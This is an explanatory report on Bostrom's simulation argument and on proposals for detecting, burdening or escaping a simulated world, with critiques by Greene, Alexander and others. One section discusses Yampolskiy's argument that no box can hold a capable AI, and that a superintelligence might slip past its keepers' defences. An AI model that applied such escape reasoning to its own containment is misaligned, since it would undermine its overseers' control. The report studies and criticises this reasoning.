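# Could a simulator be exploited by code run inside a simulated world? Computational cost and the simulation argument

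## The simulation argument, and what exploiting a simulator could mean

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we and the world we observe exist inside a computer simulation run by someone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilizations reach technological maturity, almost no mature civilizations run simulations of people like their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. This reasoning is called the simulation argument, and the three claims are its trilemma. Only the third amounts to the simulation hypothesis, so a person can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, still thinks the argument is basically sound and gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability", but declines to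 put a number on it.

If the hypothesis were true, everything we do would happen on a computer. Programmers already use virtual machines, which are computers that exist only as programs running on other computers. Bostrom points out that virtual machines can be stacked, one inside another, to any depth. A laptop in a simulated world would be a virtual machine too, and each step of a program on it would require some work from the computer underneath. That computer, with its program, is the host, and the beings who built or run the simulation are the simulators. This raises the question of whether code run in our world could draw the simulators' attention, use up the host's capacity or make the host malfunction. The answer depends largely on how much computation a world like ours requires, which also figures in Bostrom's argument, where it is easy to overlook.

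### The argument step by step

Bostrom starts by assuming substrate-independence, the view that conscious experience depends on the right computational structure and not on the material that carries it. His argument needs only a modest version of this assumption, that a computation copying a human brain in fine detail, say synapse by synapse, would have experiences. The argument still works if a program that merely behaves like a person feels nothing.

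The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) doubts this. In *Simulation Scenarios*, he gives only a 10% probability to the view that conscious humanlike simulated people are possible at all. He suspects that felt experience depends on specifically biological processes, such as electrical oscillations in neurons, and that a computer could represent these without having them. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, answers that the parts of a running computer really do affect one another, so a simulation can reproduce the pattern of the oscillations and not just describe it. Functionalists and defenders of biological views have long disagreed about whether the pattern is enough for consciousness, and Chalmers expects the dispute to continue. If the biological view is right, there are no simulated people to count and the argument stops here. Anyone who shares Godfrey-Smith's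 10% estimate can give at most a 10% probability to being a simulated mind, however the rest of the argument turns out.

Grant the assumption, and the rest is mostly counting. An ancestor-simulation is a simulation of the whole mental history of a people like the simulators' forebears. Bostrom uses these quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of civilizations at roughly our level that survive to technological maturity, the stage at which they have most of the technology that physical law allows (Bostrom's word is "posthuman").
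- f_I is the fraction of mature civilizations that want to run ancestor-simulations; a civilization also counts if only some of its members want to and can afford it.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs.
- f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

Suppose an average civilization has H people before it matures. Then for every H unsimulated people there are, on average, f_P × f_I × N_I × H simulated ones. Divide the simulated people by the total, and H cancels:

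f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

If there are 10,000 civilizations and f_P and f_I are both 0.01, then 100 civilizations mature and one of those is interested in simulating its past. If it runs a million ancestor-simulations, there are a million simulated histories and 10,000 real ones, so f_sim is about 0.99. If it runs only 100, f_sim is about 0.01. At 10,000 simulations, half of all people are simulated.

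The trilemma follows from the formula when N_I is very large. For simulated people not to be the majority, f_P × f_I must be no larger than 1/N_I, so at least one of the two fractions must be no larger than the square root of 1/N_I. With a million simulations per interested civilization, either at most one civilization in a thousand matures or at most one mature civilization in a thousand wants to simulate. With a hundred simulations, the limit rises to one in ten, which would be unremarkable. The argument therefore reaches a surprising conclusion only if N_I is very large.

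If the first claim is true and almost no civilization matures, ours probably will not either. This need not mean early extinction, since Bostrom allows that humanity might stay near its present level for a very long time. If the second claim is true and mature civilizations almost never run ancestor-simulations, they must converge to a striking degree. Either practically no one with the resources wants to run them, or laws against it work practically everywhere. Bostrom finds too little evidence to choose among the three claims and spreads his belief roughly evenly over them.

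N_I, the number of ancestor-simulations a civilization runs, is the computing it sets aside for them divided by the computing that each one takes. Both are measured in operations, the elementary steps of a computation. Bostrom expects N_I to be huge because he expects mature civilizations to have planet-sized computers and thinks that a simulation need only reproduce what people experience. If each simulation takes more computing, N_I falls by the same factor. In the example above, a simulation that takes 10,000 times as much computing reduces the civilization's runs from a million to a hundred, and f_sim from 0.99 to 0.01, with no change in civilizations' survival or their interest in running simulations. Simulators can also choose how much computing to use on each simulation. With a fixed total, they can run vastly more rough simulations than exact ones, so Bostrom thinks it unlikely that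 we live in a fully detailed simulation even if such a thing is possible.

*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) identifies and repairs a gap in the formula. H cancels only if civilizations that go on to simulate and those that do not have similar numbers of people before maturity. Without that condition, all three claims can be false, since one gigantic civilization that never matured could contain most of the people who ever lived. One repair assumes that the difference is not astronomical. Given enough simulations, the argument still holds if the numbers differ by a factor of a million, and a larger difference is hard to reach. If simulating civilizations typically had 100 billion people before maturity, the others would need an average of 100 million billion, which is 20 billion people alive at a time for some 100 million years. The other repair counts only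 people at our own point in history, such as the person whose birth ranks billionth in closeness to the first 1 MHz processor. A history that gets that far has exactly one such person, however many generations follow.

### From a fraction to a degree of belief

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the fraction of people who are simulated to the probability that you are one of them. Under this principle, if you know that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no information bearing on whether your own experiences are simulated, you should believe to degree x that you are simulated. He compares this to a stretch of DNA that has no visible effects. If 30% of people carry it and you have not had your genes read, you should be 30% confident that you carry it, even though you differ from everyone else in many other ways.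 He also argues that if nearly everyone is simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, nearly everyone wins.

Even given the indifference principle, we still need some reason to think the fraction of simulated people is high, and evidence for that is hard to get. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, notes that if we are simulated, the computers we see around us are a poor guide to the level of reality at which the simulators live. Thomas therefore asks only what we should expect if we are not simulated. Suppose that in that case there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us, and a 10% chance that there will be 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 10 to 1. For each unit of probability that we are unsimulated in the second kind of world, there are nine units that we are unsimulated in the first kind and, by indifference, a hundred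 that we are simulated in the second. The odds of being simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, the same as the expected ratio, even though the most likely number of simulated people, supposing we are unsimulated, is zero. Thomas proves that in general the odds are at least as high as the expected ratio. If that is right, even a small chance that simulations take little computation and are plentiful can make the odds high. The amount of computation each simulation needs matters just as much as in Bostrom's version, because the expected ratio falls in proportion as that amount rises.

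This reasoning holds only while nothing we observe separates simulated from unsimulated people. Bostrom and Kulczycki call an observation that would break this condition a defeater. In their invented example, we know that every civilization that ever runs ancestor-simulations does so within a year of building its first 1 MHz processor, and that simulators end any simulation whose people fall more than a few years behind that schedule. We built our first such processor decades ago and have run no ancestor-simulations, so we could conclude that we are probably not simulated, whatever the value of f_sim. A defeater could also point the other way. If we detected a fault in the physics that only a computer would produce, the probability that we are simulated would rise far above anything the counting could justify.

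Brian Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?* (2003) attacks the principle while granting that simulated people may well come to outnumber the rest, which Bostrom himself does not grant. Weatherson asks what general rule could lie behind the principle. The obvious candidate is that, for any property you are unsure of having, your degree of belief should match the proportion of people who have it. He refutes this with an invented property. Suppose someone stubbed a toe last night while listening to a particular bootleg, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom, an experience practically no one else has had. A "suman" is either a human who has had that experience or a simulated person who has not. Because hardly anyone has had it, the proportion of sumans is almost the same as the proportion of simulated people, say over 85% and over 90%. Applying the rule to both properties, the person who stubbed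 the toe must be more than 75% sure of being a simulated person who never had the experience, despite knowing that they had it.

One could restrict the rule so that it does not cover "suman", but Weatherson replies that any purely formal restriction that does this also rules out "simulated", since the toe-stubber has the same sort of extra information in both cases. That leaves a rule about what to believe before any evidence comes in, together with the claim that none of our evidence bears on whether we are simulated. Weatherson sees no reason to accept that claim. On some theories of evidence, seeing a dagger gives you different evidence from seeming to see one, and a simulated person may only ever seem to see one. He also thinks that people confuse having no reason to believe our evidence favours either side with having a reason to believe that it favours neither.

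Bostrom published a reply in 2005. On *The Simulation Argument*, the web page where he collects the debate, he summarizes his argument, which is that Weatherson misinterpreted the principle and gave no sound argument against the correct version. The 2003 wording supports him on the first point, since it applies only to the question of which observer you are, when you have no information about that, and not to arbitrary properties. According to Thomas, Bostrom's answer on evidence is that if most people are simulated, illusions about certain facts are so common that anyone who knows this can no longer trust appearances on those facts. Simulated people may also be less deluded than Weatherson supposes. Bostrom and Chalmers have both argued that people in a rich enough simulation do have eyes, because their word "eyes" refers to whatever organs of sight people in their world have.

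The suman case does not seem to hurt the principle Bostrom stated. The point about evidence is harder to dismiss, and Thomas gives a version of it that concerns how much computation a simulation needs. We ordinarily take ourselves to know that the universe is vast, old and mostly lifeless. A simulator trying to save computation would compute a small inhabited part and fake the rest. So if we do know that the universe is vast, we know something that most simulated people could not, and the indifference condition fails. If we know only that it looks vast, the condition stands. Thomas tentatively defends the second reading. Either reading is awkward for the argument, because the shortcuts that reduce computation enough to make simulations numerous also make simulated worlds differ from real ones.

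### Four meanings of "exploiting a simulator"

The phrase "hacking the simulation", which Bostrom uses when advising against trying it, can mean at least four different things.

The mildest possibility is finding out that one is simulated, which could happen without the simulators doing or intending anything. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of how astronomers might recognize the work of other civilizations, treats possible signs of a simulation as by-products of the code, such as the limits of a finite computational grid or rounding errors in the laws of physics. A glitch is an irregularity of this sort, caused by a fault or shortcut of the host. People who found one would learn something about their world but change nothing in the host.

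Getting the simulators to respond is a different matter, because it depends on what they want and whether they are watching. They might answer, intervene, or shut the simulation down. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) suggests that the people inside could do little to influence such decisions, beyond letting themselves be watched and trying to "remain entertaining". Any of these responses could happen while the host works exactly as designed.

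Burdening the host means making it do more work. Any computing done inside the simulation might do this, and Bostrom remarks in a footnote that, as we build more and faster machines, simulating them might come to take more computation than simulating our nervous systems. A nested simulation, one run on a computer that is itself simulated, would be an extreme case. The extra work could slow the host, raise the simulators' expenses or make no difference, and none of these outcomes requires a flaw in the program.

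A breach is an event inside the simulated world that makes the host do something its program was not meant to do. Software inside an ordinary virtual machine can normally take up the real computer's time and memory but do little else to it. To go further, it would have to trigger a bug in the program that produces the virtual machine. A breach of a simulated world would likewise need a defect in the host that something we can do happens to trigger.

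The rest of this report treats these questions separately, because answering one often doesn't help answer another. People might discover a glitch but have no way to use it. They might load the host heavily for centuries, or even crash it, without ever learning that it existed. Simulators might respond to something in our history that nobody here thought of as a signal.

They also affect the simulation argument differently. The indifference principle applies only if we can't tell whether we are simulated, so finding out would make it inapplicable. A burden increases the computation a simulation needs and so lowers N_I. Fear of the simulators' response could lower f_I. On the website *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom describes a paper whose author reasons that mature civilizations will refrain from simulating others for fear that their own simulators would shut them down. He objects that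 nearly all civilizations would have to refrain, because a few that ran simulations anyway could still produce most of the people like us. A breach corresponds to nothing in the formula, so even a host with many security holes would leave the trilemma unchanged.

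## The view that simulated people could reach the host

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, concludes in *Hacking the Simulation* (2022) that intelligent agents in a simulation should probably be able to get out of it, at least with the help of machines more intelligent than themselves. He takes no position on whether we are simulated. He describes the draft as the first research paper on the subject. A revised version came out in the journal *Seeds of Science* as *How to Escape From the Simulation* (2023).

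### Bugs, containers and stages of escape

Yampolskiy argues that most known software has bugs, so if our world is software, it probably has them too, and we should be able to exploit them. He also treats a simulated world as a kind of container, and holds that no container will keep a sufficiently capable agent in forever. The inhabitants may not be capable enough at first, but they can build machines that are. Yampolskiy expects those machines, inside the same container, to find flaws that the inhabitants had missed.

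He calls all this "escape", using the word broadly. In his account, the inhabitants at first have no idea that their world is simulated, then begin to suspect it and perhaps find evidence they can test. Further study may turn up a glitch that recurs reliably enough to use. Through the glitch they learn about the outside world and possibly obtain their own world's source code, which would let them change their world. Once they can pass information out, they can deal with the simulators directly. Finally they move their minds into the outside world, perhaps into robot bodies, and may gain some control over it and over the simulators. Of these steps, only using the glitch to read or alter the program is clearly a breach.

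If the simulation is nested, the first escape leads only to another simulated world, and Yampolskiy admits that the escapees might never know the difference. The last stage also requires more than Bostrom's substrate-independence, because minds must cope with a different physics as well as a different material. Yampolskiy only hopes that they can. His examples are a vehicle that lets a goldfish travel over dry land and a Lego robot that runs on a copy of a worm's 302-neuron nervous system. In both cases, people on the outside planned the move and did all the work.

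Yampolskiy's reasons for trying to escape a simulation include gaining knowledge and computing power that we cannot get here, protecting ourselves against a shutdown, and conclusively proving the simulation hypothesis. He thinks that anyone who takes the hypothesis seriously should put as much effort into escape as into studying the hypothesis. But he also says that the chance of finding a way out is probably much lower than the chance that we are simulated. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 20% chance of being true, thinks that one simulation in ten has a flaw its inhabitants could reach, and gives us a 1% chance of finding such a flaw if one exists. That person should put the chance of success at 0.02%. The possible benefits might still justify some effort, but the probability that we are simulated is not enough to determine how much.

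Yampolskiy collects proposals for attracting the simulators' attention, winning their sympathy, threatening them, overloading the host, and exploiting irregularities in physics. He thinks help from someone outside would be the easiest route, but grants that we know nothing about the simulators' society, probably not even their language, and have no device for talking to them. Since we also cannot read or write the program, he recommends studying nature at the smallest scales. He suggests that quantum effects such as entanglement, in which measurements on distant particles are correlated in ways that everyday physics cannot explain, may be glitches that we could learn to combine.

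Calling entanglement a glitch stretches the term a long way. Entanglement is counterintuitive, but it follows the equations of quantum theory, and physicists can predict its statistics very accurately. An irregularity in the host would more plausibly appear as a departure from those equations. Yampolskiy says that just scaling a quantum effect up to everyday size would count as an exploit in his sense. By that standard, the superconducting magnet in a hospital scanner is already an exploit, so finding an exploit would not give us any information about a host.

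### The Cellticks

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the earliest full account of such an escape in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Novelists had already used the theme, including Daniel Galouye in *Simulacron-3* in the 1960s, but Moravec worked through how the people inside might escape. Yampolskiy reprints the story at length.

A programmer called Newway runs an enormous version of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. One fixed rule determines each cell's next state from the states of its neighbours. Patterns that copy themselves appear, compete and evolve until some, which Moravec calls the Cellticks, become intelligent. They work out the rule and realize that their universe is finite and will run down. They look for a larger world that might save them, but at first find too little evidence to go on.

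Then one of their experiments shows that, very rarely, a cell breaks the rule. In Newway's world, a warning light is flashing because the computer's memory is overheating and the fan filters need cleaning. The Cellticks record many of these errors and notice correlations between distant places in their space. They infer that these places are close together in the larger world, as two distant cells might be if the computer stored them side by side. They use this to draw a partial map of the computer, including the program that runs them. They decode some of its instructions and find text meant for an operator, from which they learn a little of Newway's language. After an immense construction project, they display a message in giant letters on Newway's screen, asking for mail.

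Newway checks that it is not a prank, then changes the program so that typing on the keyboard can alter the cells. They talk and become friends. The Cellticks offer to translate themselves into the computer's own machine language, Newway agrees, and the old simulation stops. Later Newway gives them cameras, microphones and a mobile platform, and together they plan to look for a way out of Newway's universe too. Moravec imagined a similar future for people. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) wrote that we would want to become "full, unfettered players" among superintelligent machines and asked how we might do it.

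The Cellticks succeed because of a hardware fault and a friendly operator. If Newway had cleaned the filters on time, every cell would have obeyed the rule, and the Cellticks would have had no violation to find. If Newway had not been looking at the screen, or had mistaken the message for a malfunction and restarted the program, they would have gained nothing. They also have an advantage that we lack, because their physics is one short rule that they know completely, so they can recognize a violation.

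Moravec also skips over the hardest step. Correlated errors could show the Cellticks which cells sit next to each other in memory, but not what the rest of the memory contains, unless those contents somehow affected the errors. Moravec attributes this step to a "heroic theoretical analysis". Even granting it, the Cellticks never breach the simulator. Their message is an ordinary pattern of cells, computed by the ordinary rule, and Newway writes the change that lets them out.

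Almost all the examples of escape that Yampolskiy found in the literature involve help from outside. In a 2008 story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, humanity discovers that it lives in a simulation run by aliens who aren't very intelligent, and slowly talks them into providing internet access. Three of the aliens' days last half a billion years for the humans, so they have ample time to plan each move. In a Greg Egan story from the same year, the simulator deliberately leaves a device on the simulated world's moon that lets the simulated people do experiments in the real world, and they use it to escape. Outsiders also help in an anonymous 2014 forum post that Yampolskiy offers as a case of unassisted escape. The simulated people email them designs for special printers, which they build without knowing what the printers are for.

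These authors chose to write about slow, careless or generous keepers. Their stories make it easier to imagine how contact might go, but they are not evidence that we have such keepers.

### Either a box can hold an AI or we can get out

Yampolskiy also draws a conclusion about artificial intelligence. Researchers have proposed confining a powerful AI to a sealed environment, or box, where people can study it safely. Yampolskiy treats our whole simulated universe as such a box. If no box can hold a capable AI for ever, an AI can escape from our universe and help us to follow. If nothing can escape from our universe, then at least one box works. He concludes that either people can successfully box an AI or we can escape from the simulation. The 2022 abstract calls this an important theoretical result for AI safety research, but the abstract published in 2023 omits that phrase.

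The argument depends on a premise about every possible container, but people know only about containers that they have built or can design. However many of those fail, it does not follow that a container holding our world would fail too. To reach that conclusion, Yampolskiy would have to show that even a container built by beings with unknown abilities, unknown tools and a different physics must have a flaw that its occupants can find and use.

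The other half of the either-or is true, but an engineer trying to secure a laboratory computer would learn almost nothing from it. If our universe holds us, then some container can hold some occupants. That container would be as large as a universe, and its builders would be people we have never met. Yampolskiy suggests that we could copy the simulators' methods if we found out what they were, but people who can't see outside the simulation are in a poor position to find out.

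Containing an AI and escaping the simulation could both be possible, or both impossible, although Yampolskiy's heading for the argument uses XOR, which means exactly one of the two. If the simulators are far more capable than we are, an AI might get out of any box we build and still be trapped in the simulation, so we could neither contain the AI nor escape. If the simulators are careless hobbyists and our own engineers are very careful, we might be able to do both.

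Yampolskiy acknowledges much of this. He grants that a more intelligent builder may be able to contain a less intelligent occupant even if a less intelligent builder cannot contain a more intelligent one, so simulators smarter than us could make their software "human-proof". He also writes that escape may be possible from a particular simulation even if it is impossible from an arbitrary one. He hopes the balance will shift, because a superintelligent AI built here might get past the defences if the simulators secured our world only against minds like ours. He adds that they may have expected us to build one and prepared for it. Given these concessions, the either-or no longer follows, and the outcome depends on how the most capable mind in this world compares with the builders of the host, about whom we know nothing.

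Calum Chace, who summarizes the argument in *Roman Yampolskiy*, also doubts that our situation parallels that of a boxed AI. One difference is that people who box an AI usually want something from it, so they have to let its answers out and act on some of them, whereas simulators may want nothing from us. Chalmers, whom Yampolskiy quotes on the similarity between a boxed AI and ourselves, warns that our efforts may be in vain if the simulators have made a batch of watertight simulations and are not paying attention. Another difference is time, since a container that would eventually fail is good enough if the simulators end the run first.

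The premise about bugs is stronger in some cases than in others. George Hotz, a hacker known for unlocking the iPhone who believes that we are simulated, raised the main difficulty in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *George Hotz*. Programmers can already write software in languages that check a mathematical proof of its correctness. If the simulators had proved that no information gets in or out, and their hardware always operated within its limits, we might not even be able to detect the simulation. Fridman doubted that anyone could prove this for something as complicated as a universe. Hotz replied that we have no idea how good the simulators' tools are, and that the basic rules might be simple even though the world is very large.

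Hotz's reply is strongest if the host applies a few rules everywhere, as in the Game of Life, whose rules fit in a few lines of code. It is weaker for the simulations Bostrom expects to be more common, which save computation by faking whatever nobody is looking at. The host must then keep track of who is looking, fill in detail at the right moment and keep it all consistent, which takes a far more complicated program with more places for mistakes. The shortcuts that would make simulations numerous would therefore also make bugs more likely, which gives some support to Yampolskiy's view. But a bug alone would not give simulated people a way out, because its result would have to be more useful to them than a wrong value or a crash.

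Yampolskiy thinks we may be able to infer how secure a simulation is from its purpose. A prison or a testing ground for dangerous minds would have strong defences, while a game or a historical re-creation probably would not. But someone who simulates history also has a reason to be careful, since the simulated people would stop behaving like their historical originals if they found out they were in a simulation. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about virtual worlds that we might build, whose designers would need to prevent glitches that reveal the world is simulated.

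### What people have tried

Hotz brought the subject to a wider audience with his talk "Jailbreaking the Simulation" at SXSW in Austin in March 2019. According to SXSW (2019), he argued that a supernatural being or an artificial intelligence had created our world, and said "There's no evidence this is not true." Futurism objected that the same reasoning would support a belief in Santa Claus. Hotz also talked of founding a church to direct society's efforts towards getting out, and claimed that actions here can affect the world above. He gave no method, and Yampolskiy, who is sympathetic, found nothing in the talk that anyone could act on.

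Hotz has since played down the literal reading of his talk. He told Fridman that it "wasn't a very practical talk", and in a later Lex Fridman Podcast interview he said that many people had misunderstood it. He had wanted people to stop and think about how they spend their time. He thinks anyone who wanted to hack the simulation would first need a complete theory of physics and would then search it for exploits, and that we are nowhere near that. SXSW also quotes him saying in the talk that beings much smarter than us could build a cage that we "wouldn't even recognize", which counts against trying to hack the simulation.

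The report of privately funded research has even less support. In 2016 *The New Yorker* ran a profile of Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator. According to Business Insider's *Tech billionaires are asking scientists for help*, the profile said that two technology billionaires, whom it did not name, had secretly engaged scientists to work on breaking us out of the simulation. The claim spread quickly, and Griffin (2016) repeated it in *The Independent* in *Tech billionaires convinced we live in the Matrix are secretly funding scientists*. Six years later Yampolskiy knew of no public information about the work's progress. Without a named researcher, a method or a result, the claim is evidence that the idea interested some rich people in 2016, but not of whether simulated people could reach a host.

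Yampolskiy also lists things that people have already done without any visible effect. Writing about the simulation hypothesis has not ended the world. Praying aloud brings no measurable response, and the simulators do not intervene to stop torture. No religion has outcompeted the others in a way that would suggest special influence. The computing used for bitcoin mining has not crashed the simulation, and neither has the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, at the energies it has reached so far. People who suddenly break their routine by travelling somewhere new see nothing unexpected. Announcing that one no longer consents to being in a simulation has no visible effect either.

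Few of these attempts were strict experiments, because nobody had said beforehand what a responsive host would do. They are weak evidence against simulators who watch closely and intervene readily, but we would see the same results in an unsimulated world or a simulation that nobody monitors. Yampolskiy suggests further explanations, among them that bitcoin mining is too small a load to matter, or that the simulators did shut us down, fixed the problem and restarted the world without our noticing. If we accept such restarts as an explanation, no failed attempt can count against the idea that escape is possible.

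The list could also record a glitch as a success only if people survived it. More attempts would not fix this, because an action that ended the simulation for good would leave nobody to write it down. A long run of harmless attempts is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

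## The view that the host is out of reach and should not be probed

Newway, the programmer in Moravec's story, does not know that anyone lives in his program until a message appears on his screen. Bostrom expects simulators to know far more. In his 2003 paper, they have enough computing power to track what every simulated person believes at every moment. When they see that someone is about to look into an electron microscope, they fill in what it should show. If the host makes a mistake and somebody notices, they can edit that person's brain before the discovery spoils the simulation, or go back a few seconds and run the world again without the mistake.

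Bostrom's 2025 FAQ keeps these points and adds others. Simulated brains are part of the program, so the simulators can read the sensory neurons directly and predict where a person will look next. Superintelligent software could invent details as needed and patch inconsistencies. It could also change the readings on measuring devices and the contents of data files, so that a physicist who checked a strange result would find nothing wrong. Bostrom adds that hiding anomalies may not be hard, since our own brains usually keep us from noticing that we are dreaming, however odd the dream. He is therefore very sceptical of people who report glitches, and thinks that even if we are simulated, hallucination, false memory or fraud explains such reports better than a real fault does.

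If simulators have these powers, Yampolskiy's way out fails at an early step. It depends on a glitch that recurs reliably enough to study, and a simulator who rewinds can remove a glitch the first time anyone sees it. Bostrom compares trying to hack the simulation to "attempting to cause a nuclear explosion by smashing two rocks together". The comparison implies that trying is foolish because the host is out of reach, and would be even more foolish if it could work, because reaching the host would be dangerous. The reasons for these two claims are quite different.

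### What simulators could hide, and whether they would

Simulators who could hide the simulation from us might not want to. Bostrom says only that they could easily keep us from finding out if they wished to. He also describes simulators who want us to know and open a window in front of us announcing that we live in a simulation, with a link for more information. Others might not care. Someone who simulates a galaxy to study how stars form may have no interest in what the inhabitants of one planet believe, and may never have written software to find out.

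The host holds the state of every simulated neuron, but it would also need software to infer from those states that a particular person has become suspicious. Bostrom does not claim that the simulators have unlimited powers. He puts "omniscient" and "omnipotent" in quotation marks in his 2003 paper, and he says in the FAQ that simulators would be subject to the natural laws of their own world and might well be finite.

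He does have a good reason to expect the simulations he thinks most common to have machinery for hiding. A host that fills in detail only where somebody is looking already has most of what it needs to detect errors. The complexity that makes its bugs more likely therefore also makes them easier to repair before anyone can use them. A host that applies a few fixed rules everywhere, like Newway's, lacks this machinery but also has fewer shortcuts to expose.

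If a simulation were perfectly concealed, we would have nothing to investigate. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks people who raise the subject whether they could hope to learn about the simulation from facts in the world. If not, he says he will put it at number 4,385 on his list of worries.

### Greene's case against looking

Before the 2003 paper appeared, Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, listed the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. He put the shutdown of our simulation third, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and then nuclear war, and noted that our own actions might prompt it. The philosopher Preston Greene (2020), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that one such action would be a successful experiment to find out whether we are simulated.

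Greene argues that simulators could use ancestor-simulations to learn what would have happened if the past had gone differently. To find out what caused the First World War, a researcher would run a very large number of simulations with different starting conditions and look for patterns. Someone who just wanted to watch the war would need only one or a few. People now use simulations for both research and entertainment, so Greene thinks that if we are simulated, we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in an entertainment one.

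The next premise is that a successful test would make our history diverge from any unsimulated one. An unsimulated civilization can run the same test, but it cannot discover that it is simulated. If the discovery changed what people did afterwards, the simulation would no longer show how an unsimulated civilization would have behaved, and a researcher using it to study, for example, how world wars affect political systems could no longer trust it. Greene allows one exception, for simulations designed to show what people do when they learn they are simulated.

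Simulators would then have to decide what to do with the spoiled run. Programmers today usually stop a misbehaving program and restart it, which they find simpler and safer than modifying it. Greene does not claim to know that advanced simulators would do the same, but he thinks current practice makes shutdown a possibility we should take seriously.

The last step weighs what we could learn from a test against the harm it could do. Greene compares testing to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. Suppose a six-chamber revolver holds either one bullet or none, and you think the two equally likely. If you pull the trigger and hear a click, you should still put the chance that it is loaded at about 45%. You have learned very little, and you ran a one-in-twelve risk of dying. Similarly, we would learn almost nothing from a negative result in a test for a simulation. Chalmers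 makes the same point in Scientific American's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, saying that any evidence against a simulation could itself be simulated. The test is therefore useful only if the result is positive, and that result might end the world.

Greene supports this with a general rule he thinks scientists already follow, that running an experiment is irrational unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. He says that if the safety review of the Large Hadron Collider had found even a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, the rewards would have had to be extreme for the work to go on. A test of whether we are simulated could easily exceed that figure. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 20% chance that we are simulated, a 1% chance that a test would reveal this if it were true, and a 10% chance that the simulators would respond by ending the run. The chance that the test ends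 the world is then 0.02%, twenty times Greene's figure.

Greene's argument differs from Pascal's Wager, though readers often object that the two are the same. Pascal relied on an infinite reward, which outweighs everything else no matter how improbable it is. Greene's argument needs only a large finite loss and a probability that is not negligible, so anyone who disagrees can dispute the numbers.

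People disagree about how much would be lost if a simulation were switched off. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) sets out a theory that takes as basic the probabilities of what an observer will experience next, and does not tie them to any particular machine. On this theory, switching off a closed simulation would leave its inhabitants essentially unaffected, much as destroying a film does nothing to the characters in it. Few people would risk the world on so unusual a theory. Greene considers the more familiar consolation that other people very like us would survive elsewhere. He replies that many cosmologists think our universe contains such people even if nobody is simulating it, and we would still regard the destruction of the Earth as a disaster. He treats the hope that simulators would move us to a paradise as close to speculative theology.

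### Why Bostrom thinks arguing is safe

Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run an experiment that could settle the question. He nevertheless published the simulation argument and has kept discussing it for more than twenty years. He and Greene both hold that philosophical reasoning carries no such risk, because an unsimulated civilization would reason the same way and reach the same conclusions. The debate therefore does not distinguish a simulated history from a real one.

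The economist Robin Hanson had already suggested a version of this view in *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001). He wrote that if simulations tend to end when enough of the people in them become confident that they are simulated, people who want to live long might want to prevent that. But if many people in the simulators' own past said they were probably simulated, it should be safe for a similar number to say so here, and it might even be a problem if too few did.

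*Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near*, an essay on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, mentions a worry that a defence of the exemption has to address. People behave differently when they believe they are being watched, so discussing the simulation hypothesis might change how we act and spoil the data. But unsimulated people who took the argument seriously would also suspect they were being watched, and would change in the same way.

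The exemption covers more than pure argument, including, for example, evidence about whether civilizations survive to technological maturity. Bostrom says that if we came close to maturity without meeting any great danger, the first of his three claims would become less likely and the other two more likely. An unsimulated civilization could make the same observation. Unsimulated people would also run tests for a simulation, so on Greene's account the danger comes only from a test that succeeds.

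### Could simulators prefer correction to shutdown?

Greene also made his case in *The New York Times* in 2019, and the blogger Scott Alexander answered it that year in *Don't Fear The Simulators* on Slate Star Codex. Alexander argues that simulators who would shut us down over a discovery must be watching closely enough to notice it. They would then probably read the newspaper too, and would have had years of warning about experiments that they could fake or fix. He also doubts that ours would be the first simulated civilization to think of these tests. Simulators who run thousands of worlds would surely find a way to handle the question without destroying each world when it developed radio astronomy.

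A defender of Greene could answer that monitoring can be crude. A researcher with a million runs might have an automatic check that discards any run that strays too far from expected behaviour, without anyone reading the news. Discarding one run in a million would lose the researcher almost nothing, while a tool for correcting runs might be hard to build.

That is probably the best defence available, but it fits badly with the rest of Greene's paper. His main reason why simulators might not modify a troublesome simulation is that modifications make the results irrelevant. He has in mind changes to the laws of physics that stop simulated computers from working, or changes to human psychology. Faking a test result, by contrast, gives the simulated physicists the negative result that their unsimulated counterparts would have got, which brings the run closer to the history under study. A researcher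 who cares about accuracy therefore has a reason to prefer faking the result to ending the run. Rewinding also works, and we would lose little if the simulators had to go back only a few seconds. If they noticed the problem only after fifty years and went back to when it began, many people now alive would never be born.

The two halves of Bostrom's position therefore weaken each other. If the simulators in the earlier calculation fake results so well that a test has only a one-in-a-million chance of exposing them, the risk from the test falls to 0.000002%, far below Greene's figure, but the test also becomes nearly useless. Bostrom calls it fortunate that such tests look so hard to design. Greene's danger is greatest with simulators who can detect a discovery and object to it but cannot or will not prevent it.

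### Would a discovery matter to the simulators?

Two philosophers who replied to Greene in *Erkenntnis*, which published his paper, argue that simulators would have no reason to end a simulation because a test succeeded. They offer a series of fallback positions and say that Greene's argument works only if all of them fail.

The critics first question whether simulators care only about unsimulated worlds. If simulations are common, there are probably several levels of them, and our simulators may be simulated too. With three levels, counting the unsimulated one, we could be on either of the two simulated levels, so they give a 50% chance that our simulators are unsimulated. With more levels, the chance falls. Simulators who suspect they are simulated would want to know what happens when people like them find out.

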